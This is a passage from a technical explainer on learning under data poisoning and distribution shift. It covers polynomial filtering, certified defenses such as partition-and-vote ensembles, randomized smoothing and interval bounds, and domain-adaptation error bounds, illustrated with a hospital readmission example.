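If the adversary changes only labels, this weakness does no harm. For most patients p(x) is near +1 or −1, so a flipped label adds about 2 to the error on that record. A false input can do much more damage. For example, the cubic 1.2x − 0.13x³ roughly approximates the rule that predicts +1 when a single Gaussian measurement x is positive, with an average squared difference of 0.26. At x = 100 the cubic is about −130,000. If the insider adds one record with x = 100 and the label +1 to a training set of 40,000, the cubic's average error rises by more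 than 3. A polynomial that equals 0 everywhere has an average error of 1, so regression will not select the cubic, although it is reasonably good for real patients. The insider can make the error as large as they like by moving the false record further out.

### Iterative polynomial filtering

Klivans and colleagues (2025) solve this problem by filtering the records before the regression. The filter needs a reference sample of clean records without labels. The spectral filter looks only at the variance in each direction, whereas this one checks every polynomial, up to a chosen degree, whose average absolute value on the reference sample is close to zero. It first discards any record for which one of these polynomials is extremely large. It then repeats the following steps:

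1. Find the polynomial in this family with the largest average on the training records. If even that average is small, stop.
2. Otherwise, find a cutoff such that values beyond it are at least twice as common in the training records as in the reference sample.
3. Remove the training records beyond the cutoff.

Because of the factor of two, the filter removes at most about as many clean records as false ones. Each pass removes at least one record, so the filter always finishes.

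The filter protects the good polynomial p even though the learner doesn't know p. On clean data p is usually close to +1 or −1, so p² − 1 is close to zero on average. It therefore belongs to the family, whose members the filter checks all at once. When the filter stops, the average of p² over the surviving records is at most slightly above 1, so p can't be very large on many of them. Each surviving false record then does about as much damage as a flipped label.

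We can count the final error as in the earlier ERM example, where an insider replaced 50 of 1,000 records. Suppose the filter removes 30 of the false records. It may also remove about 30 clean ones, and the rule could be wrong about all of those patients. The 20 false records left can cause about 20 mistakes on the remaining clean records. The rule could also be wrong about the 50 patients whose records the insider replaced. The total is about 100 mistakes, or 10%, which is the 2η limit for deterministic rules. The theorem guarantees an error of at most 2η + ε.

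The proof also needs the clean inputs to be hypercontractive. This means that a low-degree polynomial cannot be small on average and yet have very large values often enough to matter. Formally, there must be a constant A such that, for every polynomial p of any degree ℓ and every t ≥ 2,

E[|p(x)|^t] ≤ (At)^(ℓt) · (E[|p(x)|])^t

Without this condition, the filter might remove too many unusual but genuine patients, and a reference sample might miss them. Gaussian distributions satisfy the condition, as do all log-concave distributions, which have a single peak and tails that fall at least exponentially. A test that gives 10,000 for one patient in 10,000 and 0 for everyone else has an average of 1 but an average square of 10,000, so A must be at least 50. The bound on the running time includes a factor that grows like a power of A^ℓ, so an A this large makes the bound much larger.

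### Sandwiching polynomials

Ordinary approximation is not enough under heavy contamination, where the adversary may add more records than the dataset originally held. The filter can limit the average of a polynomial on the surviving records, but it can't directly limit the difference between a rule f and its polynomial approximation p, because that difference is not a polynomial. When there are few false records, it is enough to keep p from becoming too large on them. When false records are the majority, p must also agree with f on most of them, and an approximation that is accurate only for real patients doesn't ensure this.

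A sandwiching pair solves the problem with two polynomials. One never exceeds the rule and the other never falls below it:

p_down(x) ≤ f(x) ≤ p_up(x) for every input x

The average gap under D between the two polynomials that bound f must also be small. This gap is itself a polynomial, so the filter can keep it small on the surviving records, whether they are real or planted. Since f lies between the two polynomials, p_down must be close to f on those records. Regression on the surviving records gives the guarantee of Q · opt_total + ε.

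Sandwiching polynomials usually need a much higher degree than ordinary approximating polynomials. For example, an intersection of k halfspaces is a rule that predicts +1 only if k different weighted scores all reach their thresholds. For Gaussian inputs and a fixed accuracy, ordinary approximation needs a degree proportional to log k. The best known degree for sandwiching was proportional to k⁶ until Klivans, Stavropoulos and Vasilyan (2026) reduced it to about k³ in *Sandwiching Polynomials for Geometric Concepts with Low Intrinsic Dimension*. For rules that combine k halfspaces in any way, they reduced it from exponential in k to about k⁵. Their construction moves the rule's boundary slightly outward and slightly inward, replaces the jump from −1 to +1 with a gradual slope, and approximates the two resulting functions by polynomials. No such improvement can help with monotone rules, because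 they require exponentially many records under heavy contamination.

### Reaching η + ε efficiently

Blanc's method reaches η + ε by searching for a randomized rule that meets the limits set by every candidate's charge. This search is too slow to be practical, even with a fast ERM algorithm. Klivans and colleagues (2026) replace it with a series of simple updates.

In each round, the algorithm has a set of weights on the candidate rules. It takes their weighted majority vote as the current prediction and gives each candidate c a score:

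score(c) = (error of the vote if c is correct) − charge(c)

A high score means that the vote would do badly if c were correct, and that the data are not strong evidence against c. The algorithm therefore shifts weight toward high-scoring candidates and starts the next round. The final rule it outputs picks a round at random and uses that round's vote.

Consider again the patients with identical records who make up 10% of the total, half of them recorded as returning and half as not returning. Two rules disagree about them, and each has a charge of 5%. Suppose all the weight starts on "will return". If "will not return" is correct, this vote is wrong for 10% of patients, so "will not return" has a score of 10% − 5% = +5%, while "will return" has a score of 0% − 5% = −5%. Weight shifts to "will not return" until the vote changes, and then the scores are reversed. Over many rounds, each prediction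 occurs about half the time, so picking a round at random is like tossing a coin, and the expected error is 5% whichever rule is correct.

The general proof combines two facts. The first is Blanc's result on weighted majority votes, which implies that the average score, weighted as in the vote, is at most about ε. The second is from online optimization, the study of repeated decisions whose payoffs change from round to round. With standard update methods, no single candidate's average score over many rounds is much higher than the algorithm's own average. So every candidate, including the correct one, has an average score of at most about ε. The correct rule's charge is at most about η, so the final error is at most η + ε. The algorithm does not need the correct rule, or even the value of η, as input.

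Klivans and colleagues (2026) give two versions of the algorithm. The first assumes an ERM oracle, a subroutine that finds the best rule in the class for any labeled data set. The scores are linear in each candidate's predictions, so finding the best candidate to add is the same as ERM on a data set with new labels and weights, and each round needs one call to the oracle. As written, the algorithm uses (300/ε)⁴ rounds, which is polynomial in 1/ε but comes to about 81 trillion for ε = 0.1. A tuned version might need far fewer.

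The second version needs no oracle. It replaces the candidate rules with low-degree polynomials and updates their coefficients by gradient ascent, taking small steps in the direction that raises the score fastest. False records far from the rest could again distort the result, so the algorithm filters the data in every round, using weights that depend on the current vote. Apart from a small initial loss, all the rounds together remove no more clean records than false ones, and therefore at most ηn clean records.

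An early version needed sandwiching polynomials. Klivans and colleagues (2026) suspected that reweighting the filter would make ordinary approximation sufficient, and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra completed the proof.

### Running times

For Gaussian inputs, the main results for bounded contamination are as follows. The symbol Õ hides logarithmic factors as well as constants.

| Method | Rules | Error | Running time |
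|---|---|---|---|
| Klivans and colleagues (2026) | one halfspace | η + ε | d^Õ(1/ε²) |
| Klivans and colleagues (2026) | intersection of k halfspaces | η + ε | d^Õ(log k/ε²) |
| Klivans and colleagues (2025) | intersection of k halfspaces | 2η + ε | d^Õ(log k/ε⁸) |
| An earlier method based on sandwiching | intersection of k halfspaces | 4η + ε | d^Õ(k⁶/ε⁴) |
| A 2018 method by Diakonikolas, Kane and Stewart | intersection of k halfspaces | Õ(k^(4/11) η^(1/11)) + ε | (dk/ε)^O(1) + (k/ε)^O(k²) |

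For a fixed ε, the first three count as efficient in theory because the exponent of d does not grow with d, but none of them is practical at a useful accuracy. With ε = 0.1, the exponent for a single halfspace is about 100, ignoring constants and logarithms. The resulting running-time bound is pessimistic, but even a polynomial of degree 100 in 20 measurements has about 3 × 10^22 coefficients, which is too many to store. The proof also uses approximations 512 times more accurate than ε, which raises the degree further. The factor 1/ε⁸ in the 2025 result makes the exponent about 100 million, so the running-time bound for 20 measurements is a number with about 130 million digits.

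The 2018 method is much faster when k is small, but its error bound is weak. Even ignoring the factor that depends on k, the bound is η^(1/11), which is 76% when η = 5%. It falls to 10% only when the contamination rate is one record in 100 billion. The polynomial-time algorithm for halfspaces over yes-or-no features has a similar tradeoff between speed and error. The spectral filter for means, by contrast, needs only means, variances and eigenvectors, and Diakonikolas and colleagues ran it on data with hundreds of dimensions.

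### Why speed requires assumptions about the clean inputs

In mean estimation, any bound requires an assumption about the clean data. In classification, however, ERM reaches an error of 2η + ε for every distribution D, given enough records and time. The purpose of assuming Gaussian or hypercontractive inputs is to make the computation faster.

There is good evidence that some assumption of this kind is unavoidable. Both papers by Klivans and colleagues cite results suggesting that no efficient algorithm can learn halfspaces with adversarial label noise if D can be any distribution. These results are stronger than the NP-hardness of ERM, which doesn't rule out a learner that outputs some other kind of rule, as polynomial regression does. An arbitrary distribution can place its inputs so that finding a good rule amounts to solving a hard combinatorial problem, a construction that Gaussian inputs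 rule out. The version with an ERM oracle works for any fixed D, given a reference sample, but for halfspaces each of its trillions of oracle calls may be an NP-hard problem. If the hospital replaces the oracle with a fast approximate method, the guarantee holds only if that method comes close enough to the best rule on every call.

Stronger assumptions also allow faster algorithms. For rules that combine k halfspaces in any way, the exponent of d in the running time is about k²/ε² if the inputs are Gaussian, but about k⁵/ε⁶ if they are only known to be log-concave with sub-Gaussian tails.

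Even for Gaussian inputs, the large exponents are probably at least partly unavoidable. For several classes, the running times of the 2026 algorithm nearly match lower bounds for statistical query algorithms in agnostic learning. Klivans and colleagues (2025) caution that, for technical reasons, many of these lower bounds do not carry over directly to bounded contamination. The bounds also apply only to learners that come within ε of the best possible error, so they do not rule out faster algorithms with a somewhat larger error.

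## Certificates that limit what poisoned examples can change

A poisoning certificate for a patient's prediction is a number k such that the prediction would stay the same if someone made any k changes to the training set and reran the training procedure. It needs no assumption about how the data are distributed. The filtering guarantees, by contrast, limit a rule's average error over all patients and need assumptions about the clean inputs.

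A prediction can be wrong even if poisoning cannot change it. *Abstract Gradient Training* (Sosnin, Wicker and colleagues, 2025) calls a prediction "certified stable" if no permitted change to the training data can alter it, and "certified correct" if it is also right. Checking correctness requires the true answer, so a hospital can establish only stability for a new patient.

A limit on average error gives little protection against an attacker who cares about one case. If a model errs on 2% of loan applications, the attacker may be able to choose which ones. For this reason, *Certified Robustness to Label-Flipping Attacks via Randomized Smoothing* (Rosenfeld, Winston and colleagues, 2020) recommends certificates for individual predictions in decisions about loans or parole.

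### Splitting the data and taking a vote

*Deep Partition Aggregation* (Levine and Feizi, 2020) is the best-known version of the split-and-vote design. It assigns each record to one of many parts using a number computed from the record's contents, then trains a separate model on each part. The models vote on each new patient.

Each record is assigned to a part based only on its own contents, so adding or deleting one record doesn't move the others. The same part must also always produce the same model, so Levine and Feizi sort the records and fix the random seeds.

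Adding or deleting one record changes one part, and so at most one vote. Each changed vote narrows the winner's lead by at most two, so adding or deleting k records narrows it by at most 2k. If the lead was at least 2k + 1, the winner stays ahead by at least one vote.

Suppose hospital A trains 250 models to vote on which ward should take a new patient. Cardiology gets 160 votes, pulmonology 60 and neurology 30. Each change can move at most one vote from cardiology to pulmonology, which narrows their 100-vote gap by 2. The certificate therefore covers 49 changes, since even in the worst case cardiology would still lead 111 to 109. A fiftieth could produce a tie at 110 votes each, so the certificate covers 50 changes only if the hospital's rule for ties favors cardiology.

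Altering a record counts as two changes, a deletion and an insertion, because the altered record may land in a different part. The 49 changes therefore cover 24 altered records. (In the earlier example with 100 models, each record stayed in a fixed part, so tampering with it could affect only one vote.)

This argument applies to any kind of model, including neural networks. Some simpler methods already include a vote. In a nearest-neighbor classifier, for example, the k most similar training examples vote on the label, and *FCert* (2024) notes that a few poisoned examples leave most of those neighbors unaffected.

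The certificate also covers backdoors, in a limited sense. If an input contains a trigger and its certificate exceeds the number of planted examples, a model trained without those examples would have given the same answer to that input. The planted examples therefore can't be the cause of a wrong answer, although the trigger might cause one even in a cleanly trained model.

### What the certificates cost in accuracy

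With 250 models, a certificate of this kind cannot exceed 125 changes, because even a unanimous vote has a gap of only 250 votes. More models allow larger certificates, but each model has less data to learn from.

Levine and Feizi's 2020 results varied by task. On MNIST, which has 60,000 training images of handwritten digits, they trained 3,000 models on about 20 images each. The models averaged 49.5% accuracy, but their combined vote was correct for 93.4% of test images. For at least half of the test images, the vote was correct and guaranteed not to change if up to 509 training images were inserted or deleted.

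CIFAR-10's 50,000 small color photographs, in ten classes, are much harder to learn from a few examples. The best certificate covering half of the test images allowed nine insertions or deletions, or 0.018% of the training set. It used 50 models, whose vote was right for 70.2% of test images. With 1,000 models, the vote was right for only 44.5%, so no certificate could cover half of the images.

Certificates are much larger if an attacker can change only the labels. All the models can then share features learned from the whole set of unlabeled images, and changing a label never moves an image to another part. With 1,000 models, this version certified half of the CIFAR-10 test images against 392 label changes, and its accuracy was 89.0%. The images must be trustworthy, because a single altered image might affect the shared features and, through them, every vote.

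Wang, Levine and Feizi (2022), in *Improved Certified Defenses against Data Poisoning with (Deterministic) Finite Aggregation*, obtained larger certificates by using each example to train several models. They split the data into smaller parts and give each part to d models, so there are d times as many models but each still trains on the same amount of data. Suppose a part goes to 32 models, of which 20 vote for the winner, 8 for the runner-up and 4 for something else. A false record in that part could switch the 20 and the 4 to the runner-up, narrowing the gap by 2 votes for each of the 20 and 1 for each of the 4. The 8 already vote for the runner-up, so the gap can shrink by at most 20 × 2 + 4 = 44 votes, whereas the basic argument would allow for 32 × 2 = 64.

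The share of test images with a correct and certified prediction rose modestly, by up to 3.05 percentage points on MNIST, 3.87 on CIFAR-10 and 4.77 on a set of German traffic signs, with almost no change in ordinary accuracy. The largest gains required 32 times as many models. On CIFAR-10, using 1,600 models instead of 50 raised the share certified against ten changes from 46.4% to 50.3%.

These shares slightly understate the system's accuracy under attack, because they are calculated as if the attacker could choose different false records for each test image. If one false record could change either of two predictions but not both, neither prediction gets a certificate, although at least one would stay the same whichever record the attacker chose. Wang and colleagues measured this difference on CIFAR-10 for an attacker limited to a single change. With the original 50 models, 67.9% of predictions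 were correct and certified, while accuracy under the worst single change was 68.8%.

In a larger test, splitting the data among several networks caused a serious loss of accuracy. Wang and Feizi (2023), in *On Practical Aspects of Aggregation Defenses against Data Poisoning Attacks*, used 1.28 million images in 1,000 classes, reduced to 64 by 64 pixels. A single network was right 52.5% of the time, compared with 35.9% when the data was split among three networks and 18.3% when it was split among 16. By the vote-counting argument, three networks can certify a prediction against at most one insertion or deletion, and 16 against at most eight.

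Computing time was less of an obstacle. Wang and Feizi made each network narrower as the number of networks grew, so training 16 networks took 2.9 hours, compared with 5.3 hours for the single large one. But classifying 50,000 images took 78 seconds with the 16 networks, compared with 14 seconds with the single one.

Voting can also help against attacks that are too large for its certificates, because the certificates are calculated as if one poisoned example were enough to change a model's vote, while in practice an attacker often needs several. When Wang and Feizi planted a backdoor with 32 poisoned images, it worked on 70% of test images against the single network and 23% against the 16 voting networks. With 384 poisoned images, it worked on more than 97% against both.

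### Looking inside the models

The hospital doesn't need this assumption if it can calculate how many false labels each model withstands. Suppose ten models vote 8 to 2. The attacker has to flip three of the eight majority votes to force a tie, so the ordinary certificate covers two false labels. If each of those eight models changes its vote only after 40 false labels, the attacker needs 120, and the certificate covers 119.

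*Exact Certification of Neural Networks and Partition Aggregation Ensembles against Label Poisoning* (Mohgaonkar, Gosch and colleagues, 2026) develops this approach. When some models' votes can be changed with fewer label changes than others, finding the combination of models that takes the attacker the fewest label changes is a version of the knapsack problem, which a computer can solve quickly at this size.

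Finding the number for each model is harder. Mohgaonkar and colleagues use a known result that infinitely wide neural networks behave like a simpler predictor, which compares the new input with every training example. With suitable training settings, each training label adds a fixed amount to a total score, and the sign of the total determines the prediction. Suppose the total is +10 and the largest contributions are +2 each. Flipping one of those labels changes its contribution to −2 and lowers the total by 4, so two flips leave the total at +2 and a third makes it negative. The exact certificate is therefore two label changes.

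With ten models of this kind, half of the correctly classified CIFAR-10 test images were certified against up to 219 label changes. Splitting the data further, among 1,000 models, lowered the number to 173 because each model was already robust. This does not show that ten models are better than 1,000 in general, since Levine and Feizi had certified half of all test images against up to 392 changes in 2020, using 1,000 models of a different type. But the ordinary certificate can never exceed 500 changes with 1,000 models, whereas Mohgaonkar and colleagues certified some predictions of a single model trained on undivided data against as many as 1,000.

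The calculation is exact only for infinitely wide networks. If the narrowest layer has w units, the network's outputs can differ from the calculated ones by on the order of ln(w)/√w, which is about 0.09 for 10,000 units, ignoring constants. The CIFAR-10 models were also very simple networks, applied to features that another network had learned without labels.

### Certificates without a vote among parts

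Several other methods avoid splitting the data. Most of them work only for small or simple models:

| Method | What the attacker may change | Models it can handle |
|---|---|---|
| Partition and vote | Any examples | Deep networks, with a loss of accuracy |
| Randomized smoothing | Labels | Linear classifiers, including ones that use features from a deep network |
| The 2017 certificate for outlier removal | Adds examples | Linear classifiers |
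| Differential privacy | Any examples | Deep networks, with noise added in training |
| Interval bounds on training | Labels, inputs or whole examples | Small networks, or the last layers of larger ones |
| Exact optimization | Labels, inputs or whole examples | One linear layer, with up to 320 training examples so far |

**Randomized smoothing.** Rosenfeld and colleagues consider what would happen if someone flipped each training label at random with probability q, trained a classifier and repeated this many times. The method outputs the most common prediction. If an attacker changes a few labels beforehand, the random flips largely hide the difference, so a prediction with a clear majority stays the same. If the majority prediction has probability p, the certificate covers any number of label changes up to

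ln(1/(4p(1 − p))) / (2(1 − 2q) ln((1 − q)/q))

With p = 99%, this gives 19 changes when q = 40%, but none when q = 10%. More noise therefore allows larger certificates but makes a 99% majority harder to reach.

Nobody has to train the noisy classifiers. For linear classifiers fitted by least squares, Rosenfeld and colleagues bound p with a formula, so the certificate holds with certainty. On a task of telling dogs from fish, 81.3% of predictions remained correct and certified against an attacker who could push an undefended classifier's accuracy below 1%. On CIFAR-10 the method certified 175 label changes for half of the test images, fewer than Levine and Feizi's 392. (Smoothing can also give guarantees against some distribution shifts.)

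**Outlier removal.** An earlier certificate limits the average loss on new cases and does not protect individual predictions. Steinhardt, Koh and Liang (2017), in *Certified Defenses for Data Poisoning Attacks*, study a learner that discards every example outside a permitted region, such as a ball around the average of its class, and fits a linear classifier to the rest. The attacker adds ηn false examples to n clean ones. For any classifier θ, the learner's loss is then approximately at most

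(average loss of θ on the clean data) + η · (largest loss of θ on any permitted example)

This is because the learner picks the classifier with the lowest total loss on the combined data, so its total can't exceed that of θ. If θ has an average loss of 0.05 on clean data and a loss of at most 4 on any permitted example, adding 3% false examples can raise the bound to only 0.17. An algorithm searches for the θ with the smallest bound. The damaging examples it finds along the way form a real attack, which shows how much the bound could be tightened.

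The bound is approximate because it assumes that training and test losses are similar and that discarding outliers barely affects the clean data. Calculating it also requires the clean data, so a hospital can use it to test a defense in advance, but not to certify a dataset that may already be poisoned.

Steinhardt and colleagues first gave the learner the true average of each class. For distinguishing the digit 1 from the digit 7, the certified error was then at most 7%, even with 30% poisoned data added. When the learner instead estimated the averages from the poisoned data, as it would have to in practice, the attacker could shift them and raise the error to 40%. On film reviews, 3% poisoned data raised the error from 12% to 23% even when the learner had the true averages. Reviews have many irrelevant features, which give the attacker more ways to avoid looking like an outlier.

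**Differential privacy** is a property of randomized training that researchers developed to protect the people whose records are in the data. In its simplest form, replacing one record multiplies the probability of any outcome by at most e^ε, where ε here measures the loss of privacy. Replacing k records therefore multiplies it by at most e^(kε).

Suppose ε = 0.1 and 90% of random training runs on A's data would predict "will return" for a certain patient. After k replacements, the probability of "will not return" is at most 10% × e^(0.1k). This stays below 50% for up to 16 replacements, so "will return" remains the more likely prediction. With ε = 1, the same argument covers only one replacement. Smaller values of ε require more noise in training, which usually makes the model less accurate.

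The guarantee covers probabilities over many training runs, so the one model the hospital trains could still change its answer. The hospital would also have to estimate the 90%, for example by training many models. *Certified Robustness to Data Poisoning in Gradient-Based Training* (2024) describes such guarantees as statistical and limited to some poisoning settings.

**Interval bounds on training.** Sosnin and colleagues (2025) certify a single model trained by ordinary gradient descent. Their method, Abstract Gradient Training, stores a lower and an upper limit for every weight. At each training step, it calculates how far the permitted false examples could push each weight and widens the limits to match. If every network within the final limits gives a patient the same prediction, the method certifies that prediction as stable. The certificate holds only if the starting weights, the order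 of the examples and settings such as the number of training steps stay fixed.

The calculation is fast, but the limits can quickly become too wide to be useful because it assumes the attacker can do the worst possible damage to every weight at once. In practice, the false examples that most damage one weight are rarely the worst for another. On MNIST with false labels, the calculation took a few seconds, while Sosnin and colleagues (2025) estimated that a vote among 3,000 models took about 20 hours. Levine and Feizi's own timings imply about eight hours, excluding the time to learn the shared features. The vote gave stronger certificates for every number of false labels tested.

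The method does better when only part of a network has to be trained. In one experiment, Sosnin and colleagues (2025) took a small network that separated normal from abnormal retinal scans and retrained its last layer on scans of a disease it had not seen. The certified accuracy stayed above the original network's accuracy until about 600 of the 3,000 scans of this disease in each training batch could have false labels.

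**Exact optimization.** The most precise approach describes the attack, every training step and the final test as one large optimization problem, whose solution is the worst possible attack. Sosnin, Knapp and colleagues did this in *Exact Certification of Data-Poisoning Attacks Using Mixed-Integer Programming* (2026) for models with a single linear layer and 80 to 320 training examples. On a set of 100 examples, the solver could prove within an hour that it had found the worst attack only when the attacker could change at most five labels. For larger attacks, it still produced a valid limit on the damage. Interval methods, which need less computation, certified nothing on these small datasets.

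### When the data arrive already poisoned

Suppose pulmonology is the right ward and would have won by 160 votes to 60 on clean data. Before the hospital receives the data, an insider adds 100 false records, which fall into 100 different parts and switch 100 votes from pulmonology to cardiology. The hospital trains its 250 models and gets the same result as in the earlier example, with 160 votes for cardiology and 60 for pulmonology. It then calculates a certificate of 49 changes for the wrong ward.

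The false records have made the wrong answer as stable as the right answer would have been, and no set of 49 changes to the data the hospital received would alter the prediction. The certificate is therefore valid, but it does not cover the clean data, which are 100 changes away.

The hospital can still conclude that either the clean data would have led to the same prediction, or they differ from the data it received by at least 50 insertions and deletions. This is useful if the hospital has other evidence about how many records could be false. For example, if only one person could have tampered with the data, and that person entered 20 records, correcting all of them would take at most 40 changes. The certificate then proves that any tampering by this person did not change the prediction, though the prediction may still be wrong. If 2,000 records came from a source that the hospital doesn't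 trust, the ordinary certificate for 250 models can't help, since it never exceeds 125 changes.

A low certificate does not prove tampering. Most of these methods give only a lower limit on the number of changes needed to reverse a prediction, so the true number may be much higher. Showing that a prediction is fragile requires finding a small set of changes that reverses it. *On Robustness of Linear Classifiers to Targeted Data Poisoning* (2025) describes a tool that searches for the fewest label changes that would do so. In one case, relabeling two training images as the digit 4 made the classifier read a test image as a 4. The paper suggests using such results to contest a model's predictions. For instance, a rejected loan applicant could ask the lender to check the few labels the decision depended on.

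## Distribution shift: kinds, limits and guarantees for shifts of bounded size

A rule learned from hospital A's records can fail at hospital B, even if every record is accurate, because B's patients are different. No guarantee can cover every possible difference, so useful theorems assume limits on the kind of shift, its size, or both.

### Three kinds of shift

In covariate shift, the mix of patients changes, but patients with the same record have the same chance of returning at both hospitals. B might have a larger share of patients over 80, but an 85-year-old with a given record is as likely to return at B as at A.

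In label shift, the share of patients with each outcome changes, but patients with a given outcome look the same. Suppose the label is whether a patient has flu. In winter more of B's patients have it, but they have the same symptoms as A's flu patients. *Certifying Out-of-Domain Generalization for Blackbox Functions* (Weber, Li and colleagues, 2022) defines covariate and label shift this way.

The labeling rule can also change. If B sends nurses to visit patients at home, some patients who would have returned to A will stay well, even though their records would be identical at both. The Boston hospitals, whose figures on length of stay differ, are probably a real example.

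B's unlabeled records show a covariate shift directly, and they can also reveal the size of a label shift. Suppose a model flags 70% of flu patients and 10% of other patients at A, and 28% of all patients at B. If q is the share of B's patients with flu, then 0.7q + 0.1(1 − q) = 0.28, so q is 30%. This calculation is valid only if nothing else has changed. A change in the labeling rule may be undetectable in records without outcomes.

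### A bound on the test error

Ben-David, Blitzer and colleagues (2010), in *A theory of learning from different domains*, proved the classic bound. For every rule h in the class,

error of h at B ≤ error of h at A + disc + λ

Here disc is the discrepancy, which compares how often two rules disagree at A and at B, and takes the largest difference over all pairs of rules in the class:

disc = max |Pr_D[f₁(x) ≠ f₂(x)] − Pr_D′[f₁(x) ≠ f₂(x)]|

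The last term, λ, is the lowest total error (error at A plus error at B) that any single rule in the class achieves.

The proof uses h\*, the rule with that lowest total error. If h is wrong about one of B's patients, then either h\* is also wrong or the two rules disagree. So the error of h at B is at most the error of h\* at B plus the rate at which the two rules disagree there. By the definition of discrepancy, this rate is at most disc higher than the rate at A. Whenever the rules disagree about one of A's patients, at least one of them is wrong, so their disagreement rate at A is at most the sum of their errors there. Combining these inequalities gives the bound. For example, if h errs on 5% of A's patients, h\* errs on 2% at each hospital and the discrepancy is 6%, then h errs on at most 15% of B's patients.

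A's labeled records are enough to estimate the error of h at A, and unlabeled records from both hospitals are enough to estimate the discrepancy. Estimating λ requires outcomes from B, so the hospital has to assume that λ is small.

The discrepancy is easier to estimate than the total variation distance because it depends only on the sets of patient records on which two rules in the class disagree. The total variation distance is the largest difference in probability over all possible sets of records, and Stavropoulos points out that even testing whether a high-dimensional distribution is uniform can take exponentially many samples. Mansour, Mohri and Rostamizadeh (2009), in *Domain Adaptation*, named the discrepancy and extended it to other measures of error, such as the error in a predicted length of stay.

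The samples still have to be large. For m unlabeled patients from each hospital and a class of VC dimension d, the theorem by Ben-David and colleagues adds a further

4√((2d ln(2m) + ln(2/δ))/m)

For halfspaces over 20 measurements and δ = 0.01, this is 82 percentage points with 10,000 patients from each hospital, and about 10 points with a million from each.

Computing the discrepancy is a harder obstacle. It amounts to training a classifier to tell A's patients from B's using only whether two rules disagree on a patient. Stavropoulos notes that testing whether the discrepancy is small is NP-hard even for linear classifiers. Ben-David and colleagues instead use fast approximate training, which can miss the pair of rules with the largest difference. The estimate is then too low, and the bound is no longer guaranteed.

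The bound can also be far too pessimistic. Suppose 5% of A's patients and all of B's are over 80. The rules "everyone over 80 returns" and "nobody returns" disagree on 5% of patients at A and 100% at B, so the discrepancy is at least 95%. The bound is then useless, even if h is right about every patient at both hospitals.

If B records a few outcomes, the learner can minimize a weighted average of the two error rates, with weight α on B and 1 − α on A. Ben-David and colleagues prove that this average differs from the error at B by at most (1 − α)(disc + λ). A larger α therefore lowers this bound but makes the result depend more on B's small sample.

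### Why some assumption is unavoidable

Suppose A treats only patients under 65, B treats only older ones, and nobody at A returns. Consider two cases, one where nobody at B returns and one where everyone does. A's labeled records and B's unlabeled records are the same in both cases, so a learner must output the same rule. Each prediction it makes for a patient at B is wrong in one of the two cases, so its two error rates at B add up to 100%, and in at least one case it errs on half or more of B's patients. More data of the same kind would not help.

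Covariate shift holds in both worlds, because any record that occurs at both hospitals has the same label probabilities at each. In each world, a single halfspace also classifies every patient correctly. The missing assumption is that the two hospitals have similar patients.

Similar patients are not enough either. Suppose each record is a single laboratory value on a fine scale, and A's machine reports only even numbers while B's reports only odd ones. Suppose also that every rule in the class predicts by a threshold. Any two threshold rules then disagree about equally often at both hospitals, so the discrepancy is close to zero. If everyone at A returns, everyone at B may return, or nobody may. Covariate shift again holds trivially in both cases. If nobody at B returns, no threshold rule does well at both hospitals, and λ is about 100%.

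Ben David, Lu and colleagues (2010) prove in *Impossibility Theorems for Domain Adaptation* that if either the assumption of similar inputs or that of a good common rule is dropped, the remaining assumptions do not guarantee success for any algorithm that sees no outcomes from B. This holds even if the remaining assumptions include covariate shift.

Even under stronger assumptions, learning can require a lot of data. Ben-David and Urner's *On the Hardness of Domain Adaptation and the Utility of Unlabeled Target Samples* shows that the total number of samples needed can grow without limit as the number of possible inputs grows, even if a rule from a small class is perfect at B. In some settings, though, most of these samples can be unlabeled records from B, which are usually cheap to collect, and the usual number of labeled records from A is enough.

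A hospital can respond by collecting outcomes at B, restricting the shift it wants to cover, or using a learner that may refuse to predict.

### Importance weighting

Under covariate shift, a hospital can correct for the different mix of patients by counting some of A's records more than others. The weight of a record x is

w(x) = (probability of x at B) / (probability of x at A)

If a type of patient is three times as common at B as at A, each such record from A counts three times. With exact weights, the weighted average error at A equals the error at B in expectation, but the estimate can vary so much from sample to sample that it is useless.

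Suppose that patients over 90 make up 0.2% of A's patients and 40% of B's. Each of them has a weight of 0.4/0.002 = 200, and everyone else has a weight of about 0.6. In a sample of 1,000 patients from A, about two are over 90, and these two provide 40% of the total weight. Suppose also that a rule errs on 5% of younger patients and half of those over 90, so its true error at B is 0.6 × 5% + 0.4 × 50% = 23%. The estimate is about 3% if the rule is right about both patients over 90 and about 43% if it is wrong about both, and each of these happens a quarter of the time. A common measure of effective sample size, (Σw)²/Σw², is about 12 for this sample.

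The hospital also has to estimate the weights, and no weighting can help with types of patient that A never treats. Ben David, Lu and colleagues prove that some pairs of problems look identical to the learner, even though reweighting greatly improves the result in one and makes it much worse in the other.

### Assuming that some relationships stay the same

A causal assumption could support predictions about patients unlike any at A. If kidney failure raises the risk of readmission by the same mechanism everywhere, a rule that relies only on such causes should keep working when the mix of patients changes. With data from several hospitals, a learner can look for features that have the same relationship to the outcome at all of them. In Boston, this search would probably have excluded length of stay.

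But a relationship that is stable across four hospitals may change at a fifth, and it may be impossible to tell from a single hospital's data which features are stable. Weber and colleagues use Colored MNIST, a dataset that illustrates the problem. In its training images, the digits 0 to 4 are green and 5 to 9 are red, and in the test images the colors are swapped. Color and shape each separate the training images perfectly, but a network that relies on color fails on the test images.

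Another approach is to train a neural network to turn each record into features with the same distribution at A and B, and then learn a rule from A's outcomes. This makes the discrepancy in the bound by Ben-David and colleagues close to zero, but it can also increase λ. *On Learning Invariant Representations for Domain Adaptation* gives a counterexample that works roughly like this. Suppose a laboratory value runs from 0 to 1 at A, where patients above 0.5 return, and from 2 to 3 at B, where patients below 2.5 return. The rule "between 0.5 and 2.5" is correct for every patient. Subtracting 2 from B's values makes the two distributions identical, but the rule "above 0.5" is then correct for all of A's patients and wrong for all of B's. The subtraction raises λ from 0 to 100%, and the hospital can't detect this without outcomes from B.

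*Support and Invertibility in Domain-Invariant Representations* (2019) identifies this loss of information as a flaw in the usual theoretical argument, because the bound applies only to a fixed set of features. It also argues that requiring identical distributions is often far too strict. For example, if 10% of patients return at A and 30% at B, any rule based on identically distributed features flags the same share s at both. Its error is at least |s − 10%| at A and |s − 30%| at B, so the two errors add up to at least 20%. The paper proposes checking instead how well A's range of patients covers B's. A type of patient can be rarer at A than at B without harm, as long as A has enough of them to learn from.

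### Distributionally robust optimization

Distributionally robust optimization (DRO) limits the size of the shift without specifying its direction. It chooses the rule θ that solves

min over θ of max over Q of E_Q[loss of θ]

where Q can be any distribution within a distance r of A's training data. If B's distribution is within this distance, the loss there is at most the worst-case value that the learner has calculated.

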